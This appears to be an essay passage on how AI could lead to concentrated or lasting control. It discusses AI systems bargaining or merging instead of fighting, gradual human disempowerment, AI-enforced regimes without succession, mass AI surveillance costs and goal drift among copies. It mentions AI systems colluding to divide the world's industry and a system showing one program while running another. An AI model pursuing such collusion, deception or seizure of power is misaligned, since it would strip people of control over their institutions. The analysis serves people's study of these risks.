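Several AI systems might also find it better to cooperate than to compete. For example, suppose two systems could fight over the world's industry, and the fight would destroy 30% of it and leave the rest to the winner. If the stronger system has a 60% chance of winning, fighting is worth an average of 42% of today's industry to it (60% of the remaining 70%) and 28% to the weaker one. Both are better off with any peaceful division that gives the stronger system between 42% and 72%.

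People face similar trade-offs and still go to war, often because neither side trusts the other to keep a bargain. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, suggests that AI could solve this problem. Parties that disagree could jointly design an AI system to pursue a compromise between their goals, and give it enough military power to enforce that compromise. The proposal is about human institutions, but AI systems could presumably do the same. If the system they designed replaced them, the result would be a single system with mixed goals.

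A truce would be much weaker, since each system could break it as soon as its own position improved. Even the joint design requires each side to check that the other hasn't hidden something in it. AI systems can show each other their code more easily than people can reveal their intentions, but a system might show one program and run another, and present-day models are very hard to understand by examining their internals.

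People could join the bargaining too. Wu suggests one AI might protect humans to stop another from becoming stronger. A government could offer a weaker AI system safety or computing power in return for exposing a plot. Bargaining would work best while people still had something to offer, such as control of the power stations.

### Losing influence without a ruler

People could also lose control of the world without anyone gaining it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without human participation. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. In the United States, labour payments are about 60% of GDP and consumer spending is about 70%.

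If AI did most of the work, these institutions would need people less. Companies that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose business to faster competitors, and countries that did so would fear falling behind. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, where governments can more easily ignore citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. In what they call relative disempowerment, people might grow richer while having less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities.

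People could gradually lose control to AI systems even if no AI plots to take it and each one does exactly what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents, no single culprit and no single decisive event.

In this account, connections between institutions make the problem worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can still buy what they need, but they have less influence over the state because it no longer depends on their taxes and they now depend on its payments. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to keep the rules they like. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people can't rely on one institution to correct another, because the same links can carry influence in either direction.

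Competition supports the narrow claim that an interconnected world prevents a single system from ruling it. An AI that put lasting control ahead of efficiency would lose ground to its competitors, just as a company that keeps its human managers would. But the claim is less reassuring than people usually assume, because a world too complex for any one system to run may also be too complex for people to run.

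Automation could make it easier for a single ruler to take control. Workers replaced by machines couldn't strike, and a state with robot soldiers wouldn't have to worry about mutiny. A system that would fail today because too many people could refuse to cooperate might succeed if it no longer needed their cooperation.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios are too smooth, with plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better. People in them watch their influence disappear without forming movements, winning elections or starting fights. Jedlička expects real people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps well before it does it, just as customers can ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. He calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity".

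Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might stop them. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that humans would lose control steadily, though he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The timing of resistance would matter a great deal, because a general strike is a serious threat only while most of the economy needs workers.

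### Rule without succession

Human rulers die, and their successors often have different goals. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could remove this and most other causes of political change, so that an institution might pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. Finnveden and colleagues say this would be feasible but don't say how likely it is. They assume the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance and can make as many loyal AI systems as it wants. Their argument is therefore about keeping control after winning it, and would not apply to a system that still depended on hostile chip engineers.

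Under those assumptions, the institution could store its goals in AI minds and keep copies all over the world. When a difficult case came up, it could run one of the original copies and ask what to do. The Bible contains no instructions about gene editing, but a stored mind could hear the details and give an answer.

Copies can also correct one another's errors. If each of three copies of a file has an independent 1% chance of damage at a given point, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.001%. The risk falls roughly exponentially with the number of copies, so digital storage could preserve a goal far more reliably than a line of kings.

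However, the lack of succession may matter less than it seems. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, mentioned in the report on lock-in, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, because dictators usually lose power for other reasons. The economist Bryan Caplan, by contrast, considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right, since a party can stay in power after its leader dies but change its ideology.

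Coups are one of those other reasons, and AI would make more difference to them. A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may turn against him, as the East India Company's soldiers did in 1857. In the scenario Finnveden and colleagues describe, an institution replaces all of these people with loyal AI systems. It would then no longer need the population's cooperation, so a refusal to cooperate wouldn't threaten it.

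The system would still have to watch for people who resisted more actively. In 2022, computing power that might match one human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, giving each of 8 billion people a full-time AI watcher would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's annual output. Computing prices have fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At that rate, the same surveillance ten years later would cost between $2 trillion a year, which is affordable, and $117 trillion, which is about the whole world's output.

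Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could manage with much less, mainly by stopping people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. This is compatible with the claim in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (Drago and Laine, 2025) that complete centralisation would take a camera on every corner and a spy in every café, because that claim is about a planner that wants to allocate every resource well. In a footnote, Drago and Laine accept that one could take over the world without being able to run it well, as many governments do with their own territory.

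### Drift among the copies

Error correction can keep a file the same, but a system in control has to learn about new inventions and new opponents, and what it learns may change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues treat this as the less certain part of their argument. They can't rule out that ordinary experience would slowly alter an AI's goals if those goals are closely tied to its other habits of thought, as human goals seem to be.

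They suggest that the institution could often reset its systems to a version it had tested, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and let many copies vote on important decisions. It could also give each copy the same facts in a different order. If the answers then differed, something other than the original goals was probably affecting them.

Voting helps only when the copies make different mistakes. The calculation with three files holds only if damage to one is unrelated to damage to the others. If all the copies had the same hidden flaw, even a thousand of them would vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Copies with varied designs would be less likely to share a flaw but more likely to disagree about the goal.

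Resetting a copy that has dealt with a province for ten years also erases knowledge that its original doesn't have. The institution could keep the experienced copy and have others check its work, but the supervisors might have to learn much of what it had learned to understand what it was doing, and they could then drift in the same direction. Capitals have long had a similar problem with governors who knew their provinces better than the capital did, but the institution can also inspect a copy's internal workings.

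A sufficiently cautious institution could avoid the problem by stopping the world from changing. Finnveden and colleagues describe one that bans philosophical inquiry, and perhaps technological progress, so that its systems never meet a question they haven't already considered. This would be an undesirable answer to the sceptics' third premise, but it would make a model of the world much easier to keep up to date.

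### Shocks and delays

Such an institution would also be less prepared for surprises. Finnveden and colleagues think it could still survive most natural disasters by keeping spare copies and equipment in many places, along with energy sources that don't need sunlight. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse.

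But they are less sure about computer attacks. A hack that would do limited damage in a world of many separate systems might do damage everywhere in a world run by one institution. The institution could keep its systems separate and different, but then it would have more trouble making sure they all served the same goals.

The longer control is supposed to last, the smaller the yearly risk of collapse must be. For a 90% chance of surviving fifty years, a regime would have to keep that risk to about 0.2%. If Arbesman is right that empires don't become more fragile with age, their median life of 130 years means a risk of about 0.5% a year, so the regime would have to be two or three times as safe as the large states of the past. That seems possible for a system with the advantages described in *AGI and Lock-in*. A 90% chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk of about one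 in ten million, and nobody could test a regime for long enough to know whether it had achieved that.

Distance would hinder a system on Earth less than it hindered the Persians. A signal can reach the other side of the planet by cable in about a tenth of a second. Between stars it takes years, so Finnveden and colleagues propose that distant copies of a system agree in advance on a procedure for settling differences when they meet again.

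Copies on Earth could lose contact too, if a war or a solar storm cut the cables. Those on each side of the break would keep learning from different events and might reach different conclusions about what their shared goal required. When the connection returned, the system would have to work out which side had drifted. It could reset both to be safe, but that would erase whatever they had learned about surviving the break.
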